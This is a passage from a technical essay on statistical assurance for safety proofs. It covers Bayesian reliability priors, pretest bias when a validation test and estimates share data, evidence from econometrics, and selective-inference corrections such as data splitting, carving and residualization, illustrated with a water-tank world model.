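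An assessor who states fewer prior beliefs needs a longer test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* considers an assessor who wants a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. If the assessor states only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the number rises to 46,861, because the assessor then assumes nothing about the distribution within each range. If one demand fails during the test, the required totals are 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the three ranges.

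With only two ranges of failure probability, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes accompany it. One compatible prior puts all the lower range's weight on a failure probability of exactly zero and all the upper range's weight on a value close to one. A failure rules out zero, which leaves only software that fails on almost every demand. A million successes would be almost impossible with such software, but this prior allows no other explanation. Salako and Muhammad, who proved the result, defend it as an accurate account of how little the assessor claimed to know. To avoid it, the assessor needs at least three ranges and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

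Assumptions that look pessimistic can also make an assessment too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that if assessors assume faulty software fails on every demand, one success would prove the software free of faults. Setting h to 1 in the Bayes formula has the same effect, because a wrong model would fail the first trial and β would be zero. Assessors therefore have to work out the worst case separately for each claim and each set of data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a related problem with logs that record a safety monitor's failures but not whether it missed a hazard or intervened unnecessarily. Even assessors who try to use such logs conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

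*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that a very long run without failures can lower confidence if assessors think successes may cluster and do not believe the software could be perfect. As the run continues, it becomes more plausible that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed. If assessors think the software could be perfect, confidence keeps rising but may level off below certainty. For example, with a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 10% probability of clustering, the paper's formula limits the guaranteed confidence to 87.5%.

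### Whether the prior is arbitrary

An engineer might object that a certificate should not depend on π because nobody knows it. There is good evidence that such probabilities are hard to judge. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people are good at estimating probabilities mainly when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn the products' true failure rates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its components, though there were only seven. They expect developers would find such high figures very hard to reach.

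The argument still depends on π when the certificate leaves it out. With β and h as in the example, reporting ε unchanged amounts to setting π to zero. Even keeping the certificate's error within a factor of two requires π to be below 0.00047, or about one in 2,100. An engineer who declines to state a prior has therefore assumed a much smaller π than a colleague who writes down 0.1.

Priors from 0.01 to 0.5 give inflation factors from 22 to 1,740, but two assessors who disagree that widely can still agree that ε is far too low. Ord and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

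Track records can make the prior less arbitrary. For aircraft software, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. They also propose counting the systems in service that have never failed that way. Neither method is exact, since a long record without failures does not prove that a system has no faults.

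For world models, the most useful record would show how many earlier models passed a comparable test and how many of those later turned out to be wrong. This would directly estimate the share of wrong models among those that passed, without separate values for π and β. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and h = 0.01, that share must be at most one in 10,000 to keep the inflation factor no higher than 2. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 comparable models that passed, none of them wrong. With 300 such models, the 95% upper limit on the share is 1%, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about one in 10,000, or 100 times ε.

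## When the proof and the test use the same data

The inflation factors in the previous section are calculated with ε fixed before the test. But a proof often contains quantities that engineers estimate from data, such as a pump's failure rate or a limit on the model's prediction error. If engineers also use the same data to decide whether the model passes, the estimates in the runs that pass will tend to be off in a particular direction. This error is called pretest bias, and Giles (2014) traces the literature on it to a 1944 paper by the statistician T. A. Bancroft.

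*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a kind of guarantee that reusing data could affect. Its method learns an approximate model of a system from recorded transitions, then accounts for the model's errors with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set limits on future ones. Suppose engineers validated the model on the same transitions used to set those limits. If the errors in that sample happened to be unusually small, the model would be more likely to pass and the limits would be too tight.

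The water tank's 500-hour test is an extreme case because every passing run gives an estimated overflow rate of zero. Most tests affect the estimates less, and the size of the effect can be calculated.

### Two correlated estimates

Suppose engineers run the tank and calculate two numbers from the same data. The first, D, measures how far the inflow differs from the model's prediction and is used to decide whether the model passes. The second, R, is an estimated failure rate that goes into the proof, based perhaps on how often the water came near the brim. Each is in units of its own standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

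Let d be the true discrepancy and r the true failure rate. D and R follow normal distributions around d and r, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Here ρ is positive, because an unusually calm run lowers both numbers. R can then be split into a part that moves with D and a part that does not:

R = r + ρ(D − d) + W,

where W is a random error that averages zero and is independent of D. The test looks only at D, so a pass does not change the average of W. Writing E for an average over many runs,

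E(R | pass) = r + ρ · [E(D | pass) − d].

The estimated failure rate therefore shifts by ρ times the shift in the observed discrepancy. If the model passes when D lies between −c and c, the shift in D is

E(D | pass) − d = [φ(c + d) − φ(c − d)] / [Φ(c − d) − Φ(−c − d)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The denominator is the probability of a pass.

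For a test with a false-alarm level of 5%, c is 1.96. If the true discrepancy is also 1.96 standard errors, the model passes about half the time, essentially whenever random error makes the discrepancy look smaller than it is. The formula gives (0.0002 − 0.3989)/0.5, so conditioning on a pass lowers the average observed discrepancy by about 0.80 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the average estimated failure rate by about 0.40 standard errors.

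The table repeats the calculation for other discrepancies, again with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the share of passing runs in which the engineers' 95% upper bound on the failure rate is correct. They get this bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to R.

| True discrepancy | Model passes | Shift in observed discrepancy | Shift in estimated failure rate | 95% bound correct after a pass |
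|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 95.5% |
| 1 | 83% | −0.30 | −0.15 | 94% |
| 1.96 | 50% | −0.80 | −0.40 | 91% |
| 3 | 15% | −1.56 | −0.78 | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | −2.41 | −1.20 | 69% |

The bias is worst for models that seldom pass, and the pass rate limits how large it can be. The bound is wrong in 5% of all runs, so if half the runs pass, it can be wrong in at most 10% of those, however strong the correlation. If only 2% pass, this argument does not rule out the bound being wrong in all of them.

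The bias can also go the other way. If the true discrepancy is −1.96, because the real inflow is below the prediction, the runs that pass are those in which D came out too high. The estimated failure rate is then also too high, which errs on the safe side. A negative correlation also reverses the direction of the bias. Engineers who know only that the model passed do not know the sign of d, so they cannot assume that the error is safe.

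These figures include only the effect of selection, since they are calculated on the assumption that R is correct on average before the test. If the discrepancy also distorts R directly, that adds a further error.

### Economists' tests for parallel trends

No comparable body of evidence exists for world models, but economists have studied the same problem in one of their most common methods, difference-in-differences. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain the method with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, which some states expanded and others did not. To estimate the expansion's effect on insurance coverage, researchers subtract the change in coverage in the other states from the change in the expanding states. This works only if coverage in the two groups would have changed equally without the expansion,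 an assumption called parallel trends.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the expansion, so researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, and usually go ahead if they find no statistically significant difference. This check resembles a validation test, and the estimated effect corresponds to the quantity in the proof. The check and the estimate share data because researchers usually measure both against the last period before the expansion.

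In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth examined how well this practice works. He searched three leading economics journals for papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that plotted such a comparison and found 70, of which 12 had usable data and met his other criteria. For each of the 12, he simulated estimates with the same number of periods and the same pattern of random error as the original, and added a steady difference in trend between the groups. He set the size of this difference so that the usual check would detect it either 50% or 80% of the time. A simulated study passed if no individual pre-policy estimate differed significantly from zero.

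With a trend that the check detects half the time, the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true average effect in only 24% of samples in the worst case. That figure covers all samples, whether or not they passed the check, so it shows how unreliable the interval can be when the check has a good chance of missing a trend. Among the samples that passed, the interval for the same study contained the true effect only 13% of the time.

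A simple case shows why coverage can be so poor. With one period before the policy and one after, equal random errors and a steady trend, the trend distorts the estimates for both periods equally. If the check misses the trend half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the effect will also exclude the true effect half the time, ten times as often as it should.

Roth measured how much selection adds to the bias that the trend already causes. For the effect in the first period after the policy, passing the check increased that bias by as much as 103%, with a median increase of 51% across the 12 studies. For the average effect over all later periods, the largest increase was 48% and the median about 12%, partly because the bias from the trend grows with time while the bias from selection need not. Passing the check reduced the bias in three of the 12 studies for the first-period effect and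 in two for the average effect.

Passing the test also had uneven effects on confidence intervals. For the average effect, again with a trend that the test detects half the time, passing raised the rate of wrong intervals in nine studies, lowered it in two and left it about the same in one. The rate rose from 49% to 75% in one study and fell from 49% to 28% in another.

Roth's formula for the bias after a pass extends the one above from one test statistic to several. He also proves that the bias is always worse after a pass if the difference in trend keeps growing in one direction and all the estimates have equal variances and the same positive correlation. Real studies seldom meet these conditions exactly, but most of the 12 behaved as the theorem predicts.

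The numbers warrant caution for two main reasons. All 12 papers had been published, and if journals prefer papers that pass the check, they may favour studies with weak checks. The main simulations also cover only straight-line trends. A trend that speeds up after the policy would be harder to detect and would do more damage, while one that levels off would be easier to detect.

### When passing reduces the error

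Newer simulations by Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, show a different pattern. In the simulated data, a policy had no effect but the treated group was already on a different trend, by 0.10 standard deviations per period, so any significant effect was a false positive. The false-positive rate was 0.717 across all simulated studies and 0.249 among those that passed a test for earlier trends.

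The test removed about two thirds of the false positives, but the remaining rate of 0.249 was still about five times the nominal 5%. Ghose Chowdhury attributes these errors to selection, because a study passes when noise hides the trend, and the same noise affects the estimated effect. However, the trend would cause false positives even without selection, so 0.249 measures the risk for someone who trusts a study because it passed, rather than the harm done by the test.

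De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille have objected to the general warning against such tests. Their 2024 paper, *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*, shows that if the tested conditions hold, the usual confidence intervals remain valid among samples that pass, however the estimate and the test are correlated, though the intervals may be too cautious. In a later version, *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-Test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?* (2026), they add that even if the conditions fail, the intervals are sometimes correct more often among samples that pass than among all samples.

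When the model is correct and the test is symmetric, as in the top row of the table, keeping only the samples that pass does not bias the estimate, but it removes samples with extreme errors. The remaining estimates vary less than the standard error implies, so the confidence intervals are wider than necessary. In Roth's simulations with no difference in trend, nominal 95% intervals missed the true value in only 1% to 5% of the samples that passed.

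Unlike a symmetric test, a test that rejects only when the discrepancy is too high would shift the estimate downwards even for a correct model. At the 5% level and a correlation of 0.5, the shift is about 0.05 standard errors, and the 95% upper bound would be wrong in at most 5.3% of passing runs. That limit is 5% multiplied by 1/(1 − α), the same small correction that applied to correct models earlier.

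The reassuring result also depends on researchers choosing the comparison in advance. *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences* (Hoshino and Nakano, 2026) reports simulations in which a valid comparison chosen beforehand gave 5.01% false positives among samples that passed. Picking the best-fitting of five valid comparisons instead raised the rate to about 21%.

Whether a test reduces overall error depends on how many wrong models it removes and how it changes the estimates from those that remain. Roth gives a simple model of this tradeoff for journals. Suppose half of all studies have a biased design, and the check passes 50% of these and 95% of the sound ones. The share of biased designs falls from 50% to 34% among the studies that pass. Even if selection makes the bias in each biased study that passes 20% worse, the average bias falls by about 17%. But if 95%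 of studies have a biased design, the same check removes too few to compensate, and the average bias rises by about 15%.

### Checks on instruments and the Hausman test

Economists have found larger distortions with other preliminary tests. One is used with instrumental variables, which affect a treatment but have no other connection to the outcome. For example, David Card used living near a college as an instrument to estimate how schooling affects earnings. The method is unreliable if the instrument has little effect on the treatment, so researchers commonly require the F-statistic, which measures the strength of that link, to exceed 10.

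Bi, Kang and Taylor (2020), in *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models*, found that coverage of nominal 95% intervals could drop to 20% in extreme cases after this check of instrument strength. The problem was worst when few samples passed, as in the correlated-normal example. Card's F-statistic was about 13, not far above the threshold, and when Bi and colleagues accounted for the check, the p-value for the effect of schooling rose from 0.016 to 0.602. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), which covers studies that use genetic variants as instruments, reports a case in which coverage fell from nearly 90% without the check to below 40% with it.

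De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's result does not apply here, because it covers tests that a study passes when the data look consistent with the assumption, whereas an instrument passes only if its measured strength is high. The check therefore favours samples in which the instrument looks stronger than it is. However, *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) finds that keeping only estimates in which the instrument's effect has the expected sign reduces bias.

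The Hausman test is closer to a switch between models. Researchers use it to choose between a precise estimator that requires a strong assumption and a less precise one that does not. In *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size of a hypothesis test*, Guggenberger (2010) proved that in large samples, under realistic conditions, the worst-case probability of rejecting a true hypothesis after this procedure is 1. In *Pretesting for regressor exogeneity*, Guggenberger reports the same result for instrumental variables and attributes it to the low power of the pretest, which often fails to detect a violation of the assumption large enough to ruin the precise estimator.

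Worst cases like these can overstate the risk in a particular application. Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2015), in *Conditional assessment of the impact of a Hausman pretest on confidence intervals*, studied data on air fares and found that a nominal 95% interval could have coverage as low as 19%. But coverage fell that low only if one unknown quantity had a value that the data strongly contradicted. For plausible values, the minimum coverage was between 88.9% and 90.3%. They still concluded that nobody should use the interval.

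### What carries over to safety proofs

The correlated-normal formula applies to a safety proof whenever its estimates and its test statistic are approximately normal. The economists' percentages do not carry over to safety proofs, because they depend on how strongly the estimates are correlated and how large the violations are in those studies. The normal approximation also does not work well for very rare failures, where the data may contain one failure or none.

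The effect on ε also depends on how the proof uses the estimate. Suppose ε is proportional to an estimated failure rate with a standard error of 20% of the true rate. A shift of −0.40 standard errors lowers the estimate by 8%, and multiplying ε by about 1.09 would correct it. This correction is tiny compared with the previous section's inflation factor of about 230, which came from the possibility that the model is wrong.

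The inflation factor is larger if the proof depends on a safety margin. Suppose harm occurs when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, a probability of about one in a million. The engineers estimate this margin with a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. If a pass raises the estimate by 0.40 standard errors, a typical estimate is 4.85, and the calculated probability falls to about 0.6 in a million. The inflation factor is then about 1.6, even though the estimated margin is only 2% too high.

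Safety engineers can often collect fresh data from a test rig, whereas economists cannot rerun the years before a policy. If the proof's estimates come from one set of runs and the test uses another, independent set, ρ is zero and the selection shift disappears. Engineers who must use the same data for both can apply corrections that account for the model having passed the test.

Neither approach deals with a model that is wrong in a way that matters only in deployment. Roth and colleagues cite an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. This does not mean that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. A model can likewise match every test run and fail when conditions change. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, state the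 missing assumption, which is that if the violations before a policy are below a stated limit, those afterwards are no worse. For the tank, an equivalent assumption would be that if the model's error on the rig is small enough, its error in use is no larger. The test cannot establish this, so engineers have to argue for it from their knowledge of the tank.

Some developers limit their claims accordingly. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026) presents a method for checking and correcting predicted trajectories. It states that its guarantees hold relative to a learned model and are not a safety certificate for a deployed system.

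Using separate data also requires a record of which data built the model, and that record may not exist. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published world model for a four-legged robot. The released files do not record which data the model was trained on. Its prediction error was 0.083 on eight of the ten available episodes and 0.085 on the other two. When the researchers trained their own model on the eight episodes, its error was 0.075 on those and 0.12 on the other two. The released model's similar errors on both groups could mean that it was trained on all ten episodes, some of them or none, so an outside assessor who tested it on these episodes could not know whether the test was independent of the model.

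## Corrections that condition on the model having passed

When a proof and a test share data, a 95% confidence bound can be correct in fewer than 95% of the runs that pass. Engineers then need a bound with the right error rate among passing runs. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor define selective error as the error rate of an inference given that someone made it. For a hypothesis test, it is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, given that the analyst chose to test it. For a safety proof, it is the probability that the bound on a failure rate is too low, given that the model passed. A 95% bound has correct selective coverage if that probability is at most 5%, whatever the true failure rate and however wrong the model is.

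No useful bound of this kind was possible for the zero-failure test, because every passing run had the same record. One is possible in the example with two correlated estimates, because passing runs can differ in both D, the measured discrepancy, and R, the estimated failure rate used in the proof. As before, their correlation is 0.5, and the model passes if D lies between −1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. The usual 95% bound on the true failure rate, r, is R + 1.645.

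### Why engineers cannot simply add back the bias

Correcting the estimate by adding back the shift caused by a pass requires knowing the true discrepancy, d, which the engineers do not know. The shift is zero if d is 0 and −0.78 standard errors if d is 3, and an observed D of 1.5 is compatible with both. More data would not solve this problem. A longer run measures any particular discrepancy more accurately, but some smaller discrepancy will then be three standard errors from zero and cause the same difficulty.

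Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, proved a general result of this kind for regression. A researcher uses the data to decide which variables to keep, estimates the remaining coefficients from the same data, and wants to know how those estimates vary given the chosen model. For any fixed values of the true coefficients, some methods get this distribution right as the sample grows, but no method is reliable for all values at once. At every large sample size, there are coefficient values for which a given method's estimate of the distribution is seriously wrong with a probability that does not shrink towards zero. Resampling the data does not help, and the result also covers popular selection rules such as Akaike's information criterion, which trades a model's fit against its number of parameters. A companion paper,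 *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), reaches similar conclusions for the distribution over all runs, whichever model the data select.

The theorem is only about estimating a whole distribution, and a bound can have correct selective coverage even if that distribution is unknown. The theorem also has an exception when the estimate and the test statistic are uncorrelated in large samples. Selection then does not disturb the estimate, and the usual calculations are accurate. Leeb and Pötscher regard this case as exceptional in regression, but engineers can often arrange it by design.

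### Splitting the data

The simplest way to remove the correlation is to test the model on one part of the data and calculate the proof's estimates from the rest. If the two parts are independent, the ordinary 95% bound is correct in 95% of passing runs. Geneticists similarly use one group of people to find promising genes and a separate group to confirm them.

Splitting the data leaves less for both the test and the estimate. If the engineers divide the tank's data in half, the standard error from each half is √2 times that from the whole, so they must add a margin of 2.33, instead of 1.645, to the failure rate estimated from the proof half. The test also becomes weaker. A model with a true discrepancy of 3 passes the full-data test 15% of the time but the half-data test 44% of the time. If the engineers give 80% of the data to the test, such a model passes 23% of the time, but the margin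 on the failure rate grows to 3.68.

Suppose the standard error with all the data is 20% of the true failure rate. If the estimate is exactly right, the bound is 33% too high with all the data and 47% too high with half. The looser bound is a modest drawback for a guarantee that is easy to understand. A team that can run the rig for twice as long can split the data without widening the bound or losing power.

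*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* warns that some data, such as readings correlated over time, do not divide into independent parts. Splitting one pump's readings into odd and even hours would be a poor choice, since a worn valve would affect both sets. It would be better to split the data between separate pumps on separate rigs.

### Truncated-normal bounds

Engineers who have used all the data for the test can still correct the bound by replacing the normal distribution of R with its distribution among passing runs. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2026) sets out the procedure for economists who report analyses that they did not register in advance. For the tank, with D = 1 and R = 3, the procedure is as follows.

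1. Calculate U = D − 0.5R, the part of the discrepancy that is independent of R. Here U = −0.5.
2. Hold U fixed and rewrite the pass rule as limits on R. The model passes if U + 0.5R lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so R must lie between −2.92 and 4.92.
3. Take a normal curve centred on r with a standard deviation of 1, cut off everything outside those limits, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1.
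4. Find the value of r for which an estimate of 3 or less would have a probability of 5%. This value, 4.98, is the corrected bound.

The usual bound would have been 4.645, so the correction raises the margin from 1.645 to 1.98. The unknown discrepancy d drops out because it affects only U, which the calculation holds fixed. This is how the method avoids the obstacle Leeb and Pötscher identified.

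The size of the correction depends on how strongly the estimate and the test are correlated and on how close the run came to failing. If D is 0, the margin is 1.65 standard errors, almost the same as usual. If D is 1.9, just inside the limit, the margin is about 25 standard errors. If the standard error is 20% of the true rate, an accurate estimate would then give a bound six times the true rate. Near the upper limit, the margin is roughly 1.5 divided by the remaining distance, and its average over all passing runs is infinite.

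A more sophisticated formula would not help much. Sarfati and Vilfort cite a theorem that no other estimator with the same guarantee after selection has a lower expected loss. When a run barely passes, its result is close to what one would expect from a model with a large discrepancy, and one can then learn little from D and R about how much the pass has distorted the estimate.

The engineers also have to state the pass rule exactly. In Sarfati and Vilfort's main example, researchers in Chennai tried two ways to improve workers' sleep at night. Neither had a significant effect alone, so the researchers combined them in a further analysis. That decision resembles accepting a model because a test did not reject it. The correction ranged from nothing to an economically meaningful change, depending on which version of the researchers' reasoning Sarfati and Vilfort treated as the rule. If researchers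 can describe only the part of the rule close to their own data, the intervals remain valid but become less precise.

Similar calculations exist for other tests. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) considers researchers who examine individual coefficients only after a test of the whole regression is significant. With a single coefficient whose true value is zero, the two tests are the same, so every coefficient that passes the first test is a false positive. The standard correction for multiple tests, which divides the significance level by the number of coefficients, does not fix this because it ignores the initial screening. McGough and colleagues instead condition on the screening, which works better in their simulations than splitting the data. Their corrected p-values require only the standard regression output. A similar method for validation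 tests would let an outside assessor correct a developer's certificate without access to the raw data.

### Data carving

Data carving combines the two previous approaches. The engineers test the model on part of the data, as in splitting, but compute the bound from all of it, conditional on the model having passed. The bound can then use everything the test data reveal about the failure rate beyond the fact that the model passed, whereas splitting uses none of it. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* shows that, under general conditions, splitting is therefore inadmissible, meaning that another procedure with the same guarantee is never less powerful and is sometimes more powerful.

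Suppose the engineers test the tank model on half the data but calculate D and R from all of it. The full-data discrepancy then no longer determines whether the model passed. With D = 2.5, the model would have passed on the test half about 61% of the time, and with D = 3.5, about 23%. The engineers therefore multiply the height of the normal curve at each point by the probability of a pass there, instead of cutting off the curve at fixed limits. The table compares the resulting margins.

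| Observed discrepancy D | Added to R, truncated normal after a full-data test | Added to R, carving after a half-data test |
|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 3.43 | 1.83 |
| 1.9 | 25 | 1.92 |

The carved margins are all smaller than the 2.33 that splitting requires, and they stay bounded as D approaches 1.96. Both methods add a smaller margin than usual when D is close to −1.9, because a run that only just passes at the lower limit probably had an unusually high D for its true discrepancy, and therefore an unusually high R.

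*Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor, 2023) describes the same pattern in clinical trials that compare several treatments and continue only with the best. Researchers could estimate the chosen treatment's effect from the second stage alone, which is a form of splitting. Using both stages with a sharp cutoff gives confidence intervals of infinite expected length, while carving gives intervals shorter on average than the second stage alone does.

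Carving does not restore the power that the test loses by using only half the data, so a tank model with a true discrepancy of 3 still passes 44% of the time. Carving is also harder to explain to a regulator than a split, and its calculation relies on D and R being approximately jointly normal.

### Pass rules without a formula

The tank's pass rule sets two limits on one number. A realistic validation might involve dozens of checks, some using settings that software has tuned to the data. Nobody could write down the resulting pass region, but a computer can rerun the whole procedure.

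Liu and colleagues use this fact to estimate the probability of a pass. They create new datasets by resampling the original one, run the selection procedure on each and record whether it gives the same result as before. They then use a neural network or similar method to estimate how the probability of that result depends on a few summary statistics. For the tank, the statistic would be D, and after enough runs the estimated probability would be close to 1 when D is between −1.96 and 1.96 and close to 0 elsewhere. The rest of the calculation is the same as for carving.

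Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, instead learn a transport map that converts the distribution of an estimate before selection into its distribution after selection. The reverse map undoes the effect of selection. If the tank's true failure rate were 4.98, the estimate of 3 in the worked example would be at the 5th percentile among passing runs with the same U. The reverse map would move it to the 5th percentile of the ordinary normal distribution, 1.645 below the true rate, where standard methods apply. In one of their examples, an algorithm chooses how flexible a curve should be by checking how well different versions predict held-out data. Across 2,000 simulated datasets that led to the same choice, the coefficients no longer followed a normal distribution, but the reverse map made them close to normal.

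Both methods need a selection procedure that software can repeat. Liu and colleagues exclude subjective choices by researchers, so their method would not cover an engineer who looks at some plots and decides that the model seems good enough. The simulations must also produce both passes and failures, which is difficult if either is very rare. Finally, the correction is a learned approximation. Liu and Panigrahi's coverage guarantee depends on how accurate the map is, so a safety case that used it would need to allow for errors in the map.

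### Subtracting what the test predicts

Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation*, propose a simpler method called residualization, which makes the estimate independent of the test. They subtract from the estimate the part that the diagnostic statistic predicts. In general this part is the diagnostic statistic multiplied by its covariance with the estimate and divided by its own variance. For the tank, it is 0.5D, so the new estimate is

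R* = R − 0.5D.

The covariance of R* with D is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Since D and R are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so R* has the same distribution in passing runs as in all runs. This holds for any pass rule based on D, so one assessor can use a 5% test and another a 1% test without changing the estimate or its margin. With real data, the result holds approximately in large samples, and researchers can estimate the covariance along with the standard errors.

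Residualization can also make the estimate more precise. The variance of R* is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, so the 95% margin falls from 1.645 to 1.42. Sarfati and Vilfort applied the method to an experiment with 408 low-paid workers in rural India who made disposable plates from leaves. The original researchers estimated that paying some of them part of their wages early raised their hourly output by 0.109 standard deviations. The treated and untreated workers had passed the usual checks for similarity at the start, but small differences between them hid part of the effect. Residualization raised the estimate to 0.122 and cut its variance by 8%, which Sarfati and Vilfort equate to having about 10% more workers. The p-value fell from 0.019 to 0.006.

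They call this a "free lunch", but the gain in precision depends on the diagnostic having a true value of zero. There is good reason to believe this in an experiment with random assignment, but for a world model it is exactly what is in doubt. If the tank's true discrepancy is d, subtracting 0.5D lowers the estimate by 0.5d on average. With d = 1.96, R* is too low by 0.98 standard errors on average, and its 95% bound is correct only 70% of the time, whether or not the model passes. The uncorrected bound was correct in 91% of passing runs.

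When a run nearly fails, with D = 1.9, the truncated-normal method raises the bound to about R + 25, because the true discrepancy may be large. Residualization lowers it to R + 0.47, because it attributes the high D to chance error that must also have raised R.

Sarfati and Vilfort do consider slightly wrong models, in which a fault can disturb the estimate and the diagnostic in any combination up to a fixed total size. Residualization then gives the smallest worst-case bias of any adjustment that subtracts a multiple of the diagnostic. The argument works because a fault could bias the original estimate as well. They add that the result can fail if researchers know that only certain kinds of fault are possible. The tank is such a case, because R is right on average whatever the discrepancy. Leeb and Pötscher similarly warned that if the variables in a regression are redefined to make them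 uncorrelated, either the choice of model makes no difference to the estimate or the estimate no longer refers to the original quantity. For the tank, R* estimates r − 0.5d, which equals r only if the model is right.

Engineers should therefore residualize only on checks that they have independent reason to expect to be zero, such as a comparison between pumps randomly assigned to two rigs. Splitting or carving is safer for a check on the world model itself.

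### Tests that leave the estimate undisturbed

Engineers could choose a test that is independent of the estimate instead of adjusting the estimate afterwards. The econometrician Aris Spanos and the philosopher Deborah Mayo have long argued that many checks of a model's assumptions are independent in this way. Suppose 100 readings of the tank's inflow all come from one normal distribution. The average is then independent of the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the average. If a test for drift or unusual outliers uses only the residuals divided by their standard deviation, passing it does not change the distribution of the average or of its estimated standard error.

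This needs no extra data and does not widen the interval, but it works only for some tests. The tank's D compares the inflow with the model's prediction, so it depends on the average and the argument does not apply. The independence is also exact only if the readings are normally distributed. If the inflow was drifting upwards and the test missed it, last month's average will be too low for next month, even though the pass did not distort it.

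Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, get a similar independence by adding randomness. Their test uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the estimate each time. If the assumptions behind ordinary confidence intervals hold, the recalculated estimates should follow a normal curve, and the test rejects if they do not. The number of resamples must be small compared with the number of observations. When the assumptions hold, chance differences between the resamples are then much larger than any small irregularity in the data, so the test result is practically random and unrelated to the data, and passing has no effect on later estimates. When the assumptions fail badly enough, the irregularity dominates, and the probability that the test rejects approaches 1 in large samples.

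In simulations with a strong instrumental variable and 100 observations, the main hypothesis test had a 4.9% false positive rate whether or not this check was run first. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille had shown that inference after some common checks is conservative when the assumptions hold, whereas inference after this check is exact in large samples.

The drawback is lower statistical power. With a weak instrument and 100 observations, one version of the check detected the problem 30% of the time using 10 resamples and 83% using 100. But with 100 resamples, it also rejected valid specifications 10.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Cavaliere and colleagues' check can also give different results on the same data when the resamples are redrawn. A developer could repeat the check until the model passed, so a regulator would have to fix the random numbers in advance.

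The check also detects only faults that make the estimate's distribution non-normal, such as weak instruments, extreme outliers or data whose behaviour changes over time. In the tank example, D and R are normal whatever the true discrepancy, so the bootstrap check would pass a model with a discrepancy of 4 as often as a correct one.

### A valid bound inside a wrong model

Each of these corrections applies to a defined quantity, here the failure rate r on the test rig. If the correction's assumptions hold, the corrected bound on r is as reliable among passing runs as an ordinary bound is among all runs. The proof then uses a world model to turn r into a probability of overflow in service. If that model omits the cracked inlet pipe, a valid bound on r still leads to a wrong ε.

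Sarfati and Vilfort make a similar distinction in economics. Researchers can use data to check whether observations agree with a model's testable predictions, but not whether the model identifies the quantity they want. A model can be wrong even if the observations agree with all of those predictions.

The Hausman test is an example where making the estimator independent of the test may achieve little. When the precise estimator's assumption holds and the estimator is fully efficient, it is already uncorrelated with the test statistic in large samples, so residualization would change nothing. The worst-case failures that Guggenberger found would remain, because violations that the test misses bias the precise estimator whether or not it passes the test.

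For ε, conditioning on the model having passed can remove the inflation factor of about 1.09 caused by sharing data, but not the factor of about 230 caused by the chance that the model was wrong.

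## Choosing the survivor among many candidate models

The corrections in the previous section apply to one model that engineers test once. Developers who generate candidate models with software may test hundreds and keep whichever passes. In a test of a world model, a trial counts as a failure if a prediction that the proof relies on turns out to be false.

A single system with a true failure rate of 0.002 had a 0.25% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure and receiving a false certificate of 0.001. Suppose a developer has K = 1,000 candidates with that rate and gives each its own 3,000 trials. The expected number that pass is 1,000 × 0.998^3000, or about 2.5, and the probability that at least one passes is

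1 − (1 − 0.00246)^1000 ≈ 0.92.

The developer will therefore probably have a clean test record to show a regulator, even though no candidate meets the standard.

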